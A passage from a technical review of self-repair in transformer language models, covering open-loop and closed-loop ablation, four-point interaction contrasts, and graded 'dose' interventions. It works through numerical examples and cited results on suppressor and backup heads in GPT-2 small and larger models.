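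*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests small disturbances more directly. The researchers rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards another direction without changing its length, which avoids the normalisation effect described above. Small rotations had little effect on the activations near the end of the model. A general tolerance of this kind should offset small changes to any signal, whereas a suppressor responds to the signal it reads.

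The best evidence that an unfamiliar internal state does not explain the backup heads' response comes from Gong and colleagues' matched sets of heads. Removing each set disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did, but did not make the same heads important. However, the sets were matched by their effect on the output, and two removals with equal effects on the output could still differ in how unusual they make the internal state.

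### Predictions for four changes to the writer

The explanations can all hold at once, so an experimenter has to record individual components as well as the final logits. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms and assume that the writer's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Suppressor heads and erasing neurons behave almost identically because both provide negative feedback, but they may differ when the writer's signal reverses. A neuron's activation can barely go below zero in GPT-2 or Pythia, whereas the gated neurons in Llama and similar models can take either sign.

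| Explanation | Weakened writer | Strengthened writer | Reversed writer | Noise of equal size instead of the writer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suppressor relaxes | Opposition shrinks, even for small changes | Opposition grows until the head's attention reaches its limit | Opposition fades and can turn into support for the original answer | Opposition shrinks as it does after removal |
| A backup head takes over | Support rises, possibly only below some threshold | Little change, because the head already contributes little | Support rises about as much as after removal, or more | Support rises as it does after removal |
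| The normalisation rescales | All direct effects grow by the same factor | All direct effects shrink by the same factor | They grow or shrink, depending on the stream's new length, but keep their signs | The factor depends only on the stream's new length |
| Neurons stop erasing | Erasure shrinks | Erasure grows | Erasure stops; gated neurons can switch to support | Erasure shrinks as it does after removal |
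| Later components respond to an unfamiliar state | Little response to small changes | Irregular response once the signal leaves its natural range | Weak response if the reversed value comes from a real prompt | Response as strong as after removal, or stronger |

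## Open-loop and closed-loop ablation

An ordinary ablation mixes the loss of the writer's direct effect with the responses of later components. An experimenter can separate them by running the ablation twice, once with the suspected suppressor free to respond and once with its output fixed at the clean value. The difference between the two results measures the effect of the suppressor's response.

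### The four runs

Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the writer's output is $u$ and the suppressor's output is $v$. The full experiment takes four runs on the same prompt:

1. Run the model normally and store both heads' outputs, $u_0$ and $v_0$. This clean run gives $Y(u_0,v_0)$.
2. Replace the writer's output with $u_1$, for example its average over reference prompts, and let every later component recompute. The suppressor now writes something new, $v_1$. This closed-loop ablation gives $Y(u_1,v_1)$.
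3. Replace the writer's output with $u_1$ again, but overwrite the suppressor's output with $v_0$. This open-loop ablation gives $Y(u_1,v_0)$.
4. Leave the writer alone and overwrite the suppressor's output with $v_1$, the value stored during the closed-loop run. This transplant gives $Y(u_0,v_1)$.

The suppressor's response restores $Y(u_1,v_1)-Y(u_1,v_0)$. Dividing by the loss in the open-loop run gives the suppressor's share of the repair:

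$$\text{share restored} = \frac{Y(u_1,v_1)-Y(u_1,v_0)}{Y(u_0,v_0)-Y(u_1,v_0)}$$

In an invented example, the writer contributes 3.0 to the logit difference, the suppressor contributes −1.5 and everything else contributes 2.0. When the writer's contribution falls to zero, the suppressor's contribution changes to −0.3.

| Run | Writer | Suppressor | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
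| Clean | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Closed loop | 0 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Open loop | 0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Transplant | 3.0 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

An ordinary, closed-loop ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.8, although the writer contributed 3.0. With the suppressor held fixed, the logit difference falls by the full 3.0, so the suppressor's response restores 1.2, or 40% of the loss. The transplant raises the clean logit difference by the same 1.2, so the effect of this response does not depend on whether the writer is present. In the linear description used earlier, this suppressor has a gain of 0.4 and a constant part of −0.3. The share restored equals the gain because the contributions add up and nothing else responds.

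This share is a fraction of the lost signal. The 39% that McDougall and colleagues attribute to the two negative name movers is instead a fraction of the net repair, so their measure would give 100% in the example, where no other component changes.

In a real model, other components also respond to the ablation. Suppose that a backup head adds 0.4 in both ablated runs. The results become 2.1 and 0.9, so the suppressor still restores 1.2, but the open-loop loss is now 2.6 and the share rises to 46%. The amount restored, in logits, is easier to compare across experiments than the share, and responses common to both ablated runs cancel out of it, including most of the rescaling by the final normalisation.

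Gong and colleagues' experiment with backup heads, described in the previous section, was an open-loop ablation in this sense. Holding the eight backup heads at their clean outputs increased the loss from 0.28 to about 0.85, so by the formula above these heads restored about two thirds of that loss.

### Holding several heads at once

If two suppressors act in series, testing them one at a time understates their joint effect. Suppose each has a gain of 0.4 and no constant part, and the writer contributes 3.0. In the clean run, the earlier suppressor writes −1.20 and the later one −0.72. Without the writer, neither suppressor writes anything, so the total is zero.

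| Held at its clean output | Earlier suppressor | Later suppressor | Total without the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier suppressor | −1.20 | +0.48 | −0.72 |
| Later suppressor | 0 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Both | −1.20 | −0.72 | −1.92 |

Each suppressor alone seems to restore 0.72, for a total of 1.44, but together they restore 1.92. When the experimenter holds only the earlier one, the later one reacts to the unopposed output and offsets part of it. L10H7 and L11H10 may well behave like this. McDougall and colleagues intervened on L10H7 together with the name movers when they edited the queries of later heads to study self-repair, because L11H10 also responds to L10H7.

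*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives a similar reason for holding several heads together. The study set the output of one head, head 3, to zero and fixed four later heads at their clean outputs, so that the ablation could not spread through any of them. It compared the resulting damage with that of an ordinary ablation:

$$M = 1 - \frac{\Delta R^2_{\text{open loop}}}{\Delta R^2_{\text{closed loop}}}$$

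Here $\Delta R^2$ is the change in how well a readout from the model fits the data. $M$ is 1 if the four heads carry the whole effect of head 3 and 0 if they carry none of it. On the fifth of the data most affected by dust, $M$ was 0.030, so the four heads carried very little of the effect. The rest could come from MLPs, small contributions by many other heads, or head 3's direct effect on the readout.

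A suppressor would make $M$ negative, because the damage is worse when the suppressor cannot weaken its suppression. For the logit differences in the first example, the formula gives 1 − 3.0/1.8, or −0.67. A negative value alone is not enough, because fixing a head changes the computation even if that head does not respond to the writer in any relevant way. The study therefore repeated the test with four other heads from the same layers, which gave −0.041, with an interval from −0.051 to −0.032. A suspected suppressor would need a clearly more negative value than heads like these.

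Both replacements must also be made before the heads' outputs are mixed. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's twelve heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. Each block of 64 numbers belongs to one head before the multiplication, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from all twelve. Zeroing a block after the multiplication therefore removes a mixture of contributions from different heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) documents this error in existing code. In an open-loop run, the same mistake would mean that part of the suppressor's output could still change in response to the ablation.

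### Where the names come from

"Open loop" and "closed loop" are terms from control engineering. A closed-loop controller adjusts its actions based on the results it measures, while an open-loop controller acts without this feedback. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses the terms to compare recurrent networks trained with and without feedback from their environment.

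Recent work on transformers also uses this vocabulary for other purposes. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), closed-loop interventions are changes to a transformer that stay in place while it predicts a long sequence step by step. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a loop for steering a model, in which a sensor reads a feature at some layer and, if the feature is outside a chosen range, an actuator makes the smallest change that brings it into range.

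In the ablation design, the "loop" is only the suppressor's response to the writer. Interpretability researchers mostly describe the closed-loop run as letting the later head "recompute" and the open-loop run as "clamping" it. Kadu and colleagues also relate the runs to causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In the first example, the closed-loop change of −1.8 is the *total effect* of the ablation, and the open-loop change of −3.0 is the *controlled direct effect* with the suppressor at its clean value. The transplant gives the *indirect effect*, +1.2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the example is additive.

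### Holding only the attention patterns

An experimenter can also hold just one part of the suppressor's computation fixed. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used *pattern-preserving ablation* to measure how much individual heads in small models contribute to learning from context. They ran the model once and saved every head's attention pattern. In another run, they set one head's output to zero and forced all heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads then attended to the same positions as in the first run, but the information they moved from those positions could still change.

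Heads are linear once their attention patterns are fixed. In a model without MLPs, pattern-preserving ablation is therefore equivalent, apart from the final normalisation, to subtracting from the logits every term that contains the ablated head. Olsson and colleagues point out that this equivalence fails in models with MLPs, because MLPs are non-linear. Removing a head could also push an MLP's neurons outside their usual range, which would damage performance even if the head had no meaningful role.

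Pattern-preserving ablation blocks copy suppression almost completely, because L10H7 responds to the name movers by changing where it attends. Removing the name movers' output only at the last word of the prompt leaves the information L10H7 reads at the earlier word "Mary" unchanged. With its attention fixed, the head's output can change only through its attention to the last word, so for this pair of heads, freezing the pattern is nearly the same as freezing the output.

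The clean-up heads in gelu-4l respond through their value inputs instead, so fixing their attention patterns would not stop them. Comparing ordinary, pattern-preserving and fully open-loop ablations can show which route a suppressor uses. In the first example, suppose the suppressor weakens from −1.5 to −0.5 because its attention changes, and by another 0.2 because its values change. The three ablations then give 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively.

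This comparison requires freezing only the suppressor's pattern. Olsson and colleagues' procedure freezes the patterns of all heads, so it also prevents backup heads from shifting their attention to the correct name. The difference between their procedure and an ordinary ablation would combine the effects of attention changes in the suppressor and in the backup heads.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tried both kinds of ablation on small GPT-2 and Pythia models and got similar results. This is only weak evidence against feedback through attention, because they measured how well the models' word probabilities predict human reading times across whole collections of text. Such an average could hide a strong dependence between two heads at particular words.

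### Holding everything else

The opposite approach is to hold all later components fixed except the suppressor. This is path patching, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes as a procedure with four forward passes. The first two record the model's activations on two prompts. The third runs on one prompt with the writer's output taken from the other, and holds every affected later component except the chosen receiver at its stored value. The fourth puts the receiver's new output into an otherwise clean run.

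With the suppressor as the receiver, the last pass of path patching resembles the transplant above, but the suppressor has responded only to its direct connection from the writer. In the transplant, the suppressor's output comes from a run in which all components could recompute, so it also includes indirect influences. For example, L9H9 could affect L10H7 through the layer 9 MLP. If the suppressor relaxes much more in the closed-loop run than in path patching, much of its dependence on the writer runs through intermediate components.

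*From Growing to Looping* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole layers. It removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without passing the change on to other layers, and measured how much the later layer's result changed. In models built from four-layer blocks, each block contained a layer that depended on many earlier ones. This method can locate dependence with little compute, but it measures only the size of the change, not its direction, so it cannot distinguish a suppressor from an amplifier.

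Clamping more of a model usually strengthens an intervention, but only partly because it stops later layers from responding. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested interventions on Ouro, a looped model that runs the same layers four times. Clamping the altered state in loops 2 to 4 succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone. After the clamp in loop 2, later loops recomputed the original answer from the prompt and partly restored it. But clamping only loop 4 succeeded just 25% of the time, even though no later loop could respond, because the original answer was already well established by then. The gap between clamping one part of a model and clamping all of it can therefore overstate how much later layers repair.

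### Cutting the path into the suppressor's query

The most selective variant changes the writer's output only where it enters the suppressor's query. The writer keeps its direct effect, and all other components still receive its normal output. Any change in the suppressor's attention must therefore come from what it reads from the writer.

The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can calculate how much each earlier component contributes to the query. Let $o_c$ be what component $c$ wrote at the last word, and let $x_{\text{Mary}}$ and $x_{\text{John}}$ be the streams at the two names. Apart from scaling and small constant terms, L10H7's preference for "Mary" in its attention scores is

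$$\Delta s = \sum_c o_c^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \left(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}}\right)$$

McDougall and colleagues calculated these terms, and the largest came from L9H6 and L9H9, the two name movers that L10H7 can read. On the key side, the most important component was the first MLP, which supplies the effective embeddings of the names. This breakdown identifies the likely source of the preference without changing the model.

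McDougall and colleagues' test for a common cause, described earlier, is an intervention of this kind. When they replaced what the negative heads read from the name movers, the preference for the correct name fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. They conclude that the name movers entirely control the negative heads' behaviour on this task. The L11H10 result fits that conclusion very well, but the remaining 0.08 means that other components may slightly influence L10H7.

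The heads can still suppress both names when they attend to them equally. If L10H7 attends equally to "Mary" and "John", it lowers both logits by similar amounts and has little effect on their difference. This is consistent with the closed-loop result, in which L10H7's contribution to the logit difference rose from clearly negative to slightly above zero.

Replacing the name movers' output with their output on another prompt makes the result more convincing than replacing it with zeros would. The replacement has a normal size and form but promotes a different name, and the negative head has no copy of that name to attend to. General damage to the input is therefore a less likely explanation. However, the test measured attention, not the final logits, so it does not show what share of the loss the two heads restore.

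### What patching one head at a time can miss

Researchers usually patch one head, record the logit difference, and restore that head before patching the next. Kadu and colleagues examined what these single-site experiments can establish about two connected heads. Let $a$ be the writer's contribution and $b$ the suppressor's. If an experimenter changes $a$, the model computes $b$, which in the first example follows the line $b = -0.3 - 0.4a$. If the experimenter changes $b$ instead, $a$ stays at 3. Every single-site result therefore lies on one of these two lines.

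Two theories that agree on those lines fit the data equally well, even if they disagree everywhere else. For instance, the logit difference could be a simple sum, or it could include an interaction:

$$Y = 2 + a + b \qquad\text{or}\qquad Y = 2 + a + b + k\,(a-3)(b + 0.3 + 0.4a)$$

The extra term is zero whenever the writer is at its clean value or the suppressor is at its recomputed value, so both theories predict 3.5 for the clean run, 1.7 for the closed-loop ablation and 4.7 for the transplant. They differ on the open-loop ablation, where the simple sum predicts 0.5 and the theory with the extra term predicts 1.4 for $k = 0.25$. If the interaction exists, the suppressor's response restores only 0.3 when the writer is absent, although the transplant would still show an effect of 1.2. Detecting the interaction therefore requires changing the writer and fixing the suppressor in the same run.

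Kadu and colleagues proved that the interactions single-site patching can miss depend on how the heads are connected. If the later head responds linearly, single-site patching can miss a simple product of the two signals, as in this example. If the signal passes through a normalisation, only polynomial terms of degree five or higher can be missed. If it passes through a softmax, no polynomial term can be missed completely. L10H7's attention uses a softmax, so in principle single-site experiments could reveal an interaction with the name movers. However, the proofs assume one number per head and measurements along entire curves, and a real experiment may not have enough data near the informative points.

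Single-site patching leaves a larger share of the possibilities open as the number of heads grows. With two heads, polynomials of degree three or lower have ten independent terms. If the connections are straight lines, single-site patching determines seven combinations of these terms and leaves 30% of the possibilities open. With five heads, it determines 16 of 56 and leaves 71.4% open.

Kadu and colleagues also analysed 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single-site patching always had some sensitivity to the interactions they considered. But in 171 runs, changing both layers together would have made the interaction suggested by the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square. This compares the sensitivity of two experimental designs and does not show that the models contain such interactions.

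In most of these runs, changing the earlier layer hardly moved the later one along the direction that separates the two answers. The median slope was 0.036 in standardised units, so clamping the later layer would make little difference. Open-loop ablation is therefore most useful where the weights or an ordinary ablation already suggest a strong dependence. There can still be feedback between two particular heads when the slope between their whole layers is small.

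### The four-point contrast

To test for interactions directly, Kadu and colleagues combine four readouts:

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,v_0) - Y(u_0,v) + Y(u_0,v_0)$$

This *four-point contrast* is zero if a change in the later head has the same effect on the output whether or not the earlier head has changed. With $u = u_1$ and $v = v_1$, the four readouts are the four runs described above. The contrast then equals the amount the suppressor restores after the ablation minus the effect of the transplant. In the first example, the contrast is 1.7 − 0.5 − 4.7 + 3.5 = 0. With the added interaction, it would be −0.9.

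Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast for four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in GPT-2 small. For each pair of heads, they set both outputs to values between, and somewhat beyond, those from the original prompt and other prompts. They tested 256 combinations of these values per pair on each prompt. In the median case, the typical contrast was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's own typical effect. The largest deviation within a case had a median of 17.4%.

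They repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight templates, using criteria fixed beforehand. The contrast was small in all eight templates. They could not tell whether it was larger than the contrast for early heads with no known role in the task, because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise. Their plan required every criterion to be met, so they still describe the result as exploratory.

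The missing runs were necessary. Kadu and colleagues tried to predict the contrast from single-site data with a cubic formula, but the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

The contrast shows only that the model combines the two forced outputs almost additively. It does not show that the S-inhibition heads have little influence on the name movers, because their main known influence is on where the name movers attend, and forcing the name movers' output blocks that influence.

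For the same reason, strong negative feedback can leave the contrast at zero. The table below shows the first example at different gains, with the suppressor's constant part held at −0.3.

| Gain | Clean run | Closed loop | Open loop | Amount restored | Four-point contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 0 |

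The gain describes how the suppressor's output depends on the writer's, while the contrast describes how the final logit difference depends on the two outputs when both are fixed. In an additive model, the contrast is zero for any gain. A small contrast is still useful for studying feedback, because it means the open-loop comparison and the transplant should give similar estimates of the suppressor's effect. Kadu and colleagues did not test this for a name mover and a negative name mover.

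Removing both heads is a different experiment, although the arithmetic looks similar. In the first example, the logit difference is 3.5 with both heads intact, 1.7 without the writer, 5.0 without the suppressor and 2.0 without either. The interaction is 2.0 − 1.7 − 5.0 + 3.5 = −1.2, which reflects the feedback because the suppressor could still respond when only the writer was removed. *Mechanistic Tomography* reports −1.83 from the same kind of experiment on the name movers and negative name movers. That figure would measure feedback alone only if the heads' outputs combined additively.

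### Signal or disturbance

The four logit differences cannot distinguish a suppressor from a backup head. A backup head whose contribution rises from 0 to 1.2 gives the same four values as the first example if everything else contributes 0.5 instead of 2.0. Telling the two kinds of head apart also requires recording the later head's own contribution in the clean run.

The open-loop run also creates an unnatural state in which the suppressor still writes strongly against "Mary" even though the name movers no longer promote that name. Later components may react to this combination, which would change the apparent size of the repair. A small four-point contrast makes a large reaction of this kind less likely. The contrast cannot explain why the suppressor changed, because the experiment uses the suppressor's new output as a stored value.

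A suppressor might relax from −1.5 to −0.3 because the signal for "Mary" has disappeared, or because the replacement has disturbed its input and scattered its attention. In the second case, random noise of the same size could have had the same effect. All four runs would give the same results under both explanations. Even if the lost signal is the cause, Ahmad and colleagues point out that a single deletion cannot distinguish a proportional response from a sudden switch. An experimenter therefore also needs to test graded doses of the signal, as well as disturbances that match the replacement in size but leave the signal intact.

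## Graded interventions that separate feedback from disturbance

Suppose removing a writer raises a later head's contribution to the logit difference by 1.2. If the head responds in proportion to the writer's signal, removing half the signal would raise the contribution by 0.6. If the head switches on only once most of the signal is gone, removing half would not change the contribution. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs a scale that gives the signal's strength at each setting.

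### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues built such a scale from pairs of prompts with opposite answers. In their main task, a language model judges whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The writers are one or two MLP neurons per model. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner prompt cuts the model's margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so an experimenter can set its signal exactly by changing a single number.

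Let $a$ be the writer's activation on the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint $m$ is what the two prompts have in common, and the contrast $\Delta$ is what separates them:

$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2} \qquad\qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

Setting the activation to some value $v$ then gives the *dose*

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 at the clean activation. It is 0 at the midpoint, where the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 at the partner's activation, where the signal is fully reversed. Below −1, the writer's signal for the wrong verdict is stronger than the partner prompt would produce.

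Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, and the contrast for the true statement is −4. Setting the activation to 4 gives a dose of 2 × (3 − 4)/(−4) = 0.5, half the clean signal. Setting it to zero gives 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5, so zero ablation reverses the signal instead of removing it. On the false statement, the contrast is +4 and the same ablation gives a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal.

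The dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. The table adds a second pair with the same midpoint but closer activations, 3.2 and 2.8, and gives the doses on the true statement.

| Replacement value | Dose if the activations are 5 and 1 | Dose if the activations are 3.2 and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.5 | −15 |
| An average of 2.6 over reference prompts | −0.2 | −2 |
| 5, from another true statement | +1 | +10 |
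| 1, from another false statement | −1 | −10 |

The same problem occurs with real writers. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts contain both answers equally often, but Ahmad and colleagues found individual pairs with doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. With resample ablation from a balanced set of prompts, the dose is about equally likely to be near +1, which changes nothing, or near −1, which is a full reversal. For the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 in GPT-2 small, the median dose under mean ablation is almost exactly 0, but 40% of pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9 fall outside the range −1 to +1.

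With the usual ablations, the experimenter cannot choose the size of the intervention, which varies from prompt to prompt. This variation might explain some of the scatter in earlier studies of self-repair, because even a component with a fixed slope would respond by different amounts on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this explanation on the data from those studies.

### Measuring a contribution in the altered model

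Three runs show what a later component contributes at a given dose:

1. Run the prompt with the writer at dose $\lambda$ and record the margin between the right and the wrong verdict.
2. Run the partner prompt with its writer at the same dose on the partner's own scale, and record the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, but give the later component the activation from the second.

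The contribution $E$ is the margin in the first run minus the margin in the third. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict in the altered model and negative if the component opposes that verdict. The writer gets the same dose in both runs, so the loss of the writer's direct effect cancels out.

Ahmad and colleagues found that for most components this contribution is close to a straight line between doses of −1 and +1:

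$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ marks a counterweight, and a positive one marks a *relay*. The intercept is the contribution at dose 0, where the writer has the same activation on both prompts and so carries no information about which prompt the model was given. "Own" therefore measures the information about the answer that reaches the component by other routes. It differs from the constant part $b$ in the earlier definition of feedback, because anything the component writes equally on both prompts cancels out of $E$.

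Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B is one of the strongest counterweights. Its intercept on true statements is −1.78 and its slope is −1.16. The line gives −2.94 in the clean run and −0.62 at full reversal, compared with measured values of −2.86 and −0.50.

Suppose a suppressor writes −1 at dose +1, 0 at dose 0 and +1 at dose −1, where positive values favour the original answer. The slope depends on whether the replacement activation in the third run comes from the partner prompt with its writer at the same dose, as in the procedure above, or from a clean run of the partner prompt.

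| Dose | Suppressor's output | $E$ with an altered partner as donor | $E$ with a clean partner as donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 + 1 = +2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The slope is −2 with an altered partner and −1 with a clean one, although the suppressor behaves identically. Coefficients from the two conventions are therefore comparable only after rescaling by a factor of about two. The example also shows why a suppressor can appear to support the original answer at negative doses. At those doses the writer promotes the wrong answer, so the suppressor helps the right one by still opposing the writer's signal.

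### Results in four larger models

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. All slopes for these models use the altered partner as donor. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose the later components, picking those that most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". They fixed this selection before applying any doses.

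The writers could reach 81 of these components. Of those, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components, because the selection covers only those with an obvious link to truth or falsity.

Most of this evidence concerns MLP neurons. Only 26 of the 81 components belong to attention heads, and each is a single channel or direction within a head. Eighteen of these had reliable slopes, and 16 of those slopes were negative. But the median slope was about 0.002 in magnitude for single attention channels, compared with 0.029 for neurons.

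The researchers tested the line by fitting it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measuring the contributions at +½ and −½. The fitted lines explained 65% of the variance at the new doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. These figures depend on giving true and false statements separate intercepts with a shared slope. With one intercept for both, the held-out $R^2$ for Mistral was −0.41, which is worse than predicting each component's average.

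Rescaling by the final normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. In half of the twelve comparisons behind that figure, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

Changing the writer in a different way also produces the response. Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate perturbation across all layers to control the verdict. Of 31 components that were inert or opposed the right verdict in the clean run, 15 came to support it under the original intervention, under the trained perturbation and under both together. The pretrained models also contain counterweights before instruction tuning.

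Components whose input weights align more closely with the vector the writer adds to the stream tend to have slopes that are larger in magnitude, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. The alignment does not predict the slope's sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with the component's contribution in the clean run.

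### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

The experiment on the name task is more directly relevant to negative feedback between heads. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is the right answer, with 300 pairs at each dose. The writers were L9H6 and L9H9 together, and ten heads in layers 10 and 11 could respond. A head follows the law if its slope is reliably different from zero and an added quadratic term is no larger than the slope.

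| Head | Role | Slope $\gamma$ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
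| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, and L10H7's slope is seven times the next largest. Only L10H7 is a known suppressor. The other six are a name mover and five heads that the researchers class as backups, including L11H6, which was not among the original eight. The negative slopes of these six heads do not mean that they oppose the right name in the clean run.

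The slopes in this table use a clean partner as donor, while those for the larger models use an altered partner. If L10H7's response were exactly linear, its slope with an altered partner would be about −1.77. The count of seven also depends on the convention, because all ten heads have reliable slopes when the donor is an altered partner. Under either convention, the slope differs from the gain $g$ defined earlier, which measures opposition per logit of the writer's signal. The slope is per unit of dose, which is half the difference between the writers' outputs on the two prompts and not a fixed number of logits.

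Heads with larger slopes tend to have query weights that align more closely with what the name movers write. The rank correlation across the ten heads is 0.82, while the correlations for the key and value weights are both about −0.25. This fits copy suppression, which works through the query. With only ten heads, the result is better treated as support for that mechanism than as a way to predict slopes.

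L11H10 is the only head with a clearly curved response. Its contribution falls and then rises as the dose goes from +1 to −1, and a straight line explains only 41% of the variation. L11H10 reads the output of L10H7, which was free to change in this experiment. When Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the set of heads whose dose they controlled, the line explained 97%, and L11H10's slope went from −0.070 to −0.270. The other heads' slopes changed by at most 27%.

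The starting value of −0.070 is twice the −0.035 in the table, so these two figures apparently use the altered partner as donor. The result fits two suppressors in series, where the earlier one masks part of the later one's response. However, L10H7's output changed with the dose, so L11H10 may also have responded to that change. Repeating the doses with L10H7's output fixed would separate the two effects.

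### Where the line fails

The held-out doses of +½ and −½ lie between the doses used for fitting, so the test involves interpolation, and any smooth response would pass it reasonably well. Across 324 held-out averages in the larger models, the sum of squared errors, in units of the squared standard error, is 7,501 for the fitted lines, 1,929 for straight segments between neighbouring measured doses, and 1,188 for a quadratic curve. The responses therefore bend measurably, although adding the quadratic term typically changes the slope by less than 3%.

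The line soon stops matching the measurements at doses outside the range from −1 to +1. For the Qwen neuron described above, it predicts +1.7 at a dose of −3 and +6.4 at −7, whereas the measured contributions on true statements are +2.9 and +4.1. The response first becomes steeper than the line and then levels off. In GPT-2 small, eight of the ten heads depart from their lines before the dose reaches −7, and the lines for the other two are almost flat.

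Neuron 13669 in layer 31 of Mistral behaves most like a switch. On true statements, its contribution rises only from −1.93 to −1.47 as the dose goes from +1 to −1, then jumps to +0.23 at −3. A line fitted to its contributions predicts the held-out doses no better than its average contribution does. The neuron already opposes the right verdict strongly in the clean run, so it is not a dormant backup. A dose of −3 also puts the writer in a state that natural prompts do not produce.

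The fits use averages over hundreds of prompts, and averaging can make sharp switches look like a straight line. If the component switched at a different dose on each prompt, and these thresholds were spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response would be straight. The responses on single prompts would show whether this is happening.

The test on attention heads covers one small model and one task, using heads that earlier studies had identified. It shows that the law can describe both heads and neurons, but does not estimate how common such heads are.

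### Whether self-repair is only a standing coupling

The responses at moderate doses support Ahmad and colleagues' view that an ablation releases a coupling already present in the intact model. At a dose of +½, the writer's output still favours the right answer, so a component that responds only to serious damage should not have changed yet. But most of the 68 components have already begun to change, by roughly the amount their slopes predict.

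Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) also found gradual change in a separate experiment, reported in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They moved the outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small step by step from their clean values to their values on another prompt. At each step they measured the interaction, which is how much a head's effect on the output depends on the state of the rest of the model. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, with no sudden onset. They measured only the final output, so the experiment doesn't show which later components were responsible, and the result is also an average over prompts.

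Gupta and colleagues found that copy suppression heads account for only part of the repair in GPT-2 XL. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the drop in logit difference. Copy suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this, and the other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. The copy suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the clean run, so even if they had stopped suppressing altogether, they could not have restored the full 0.97. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other heads and MLPs restored at least twice as much as the copy suppression heads did.

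Some of those other components could be unidentified suppressors, or backup heads with a standing negative slope. Gupta and colleagues tested one version of this idea in a second experiment on six Pythia models, in which they subtracted the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The copy suppression heads opposed the correct name less, as they do after a full removal. The backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although a full removal had raised it.

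The backup heads therefore do not respond directly to the retrieval heads' output, but a standing coupling could still run through intermediate components. Part of L11H10's response to the name movers seems to take such an indirect route, through L10H7.

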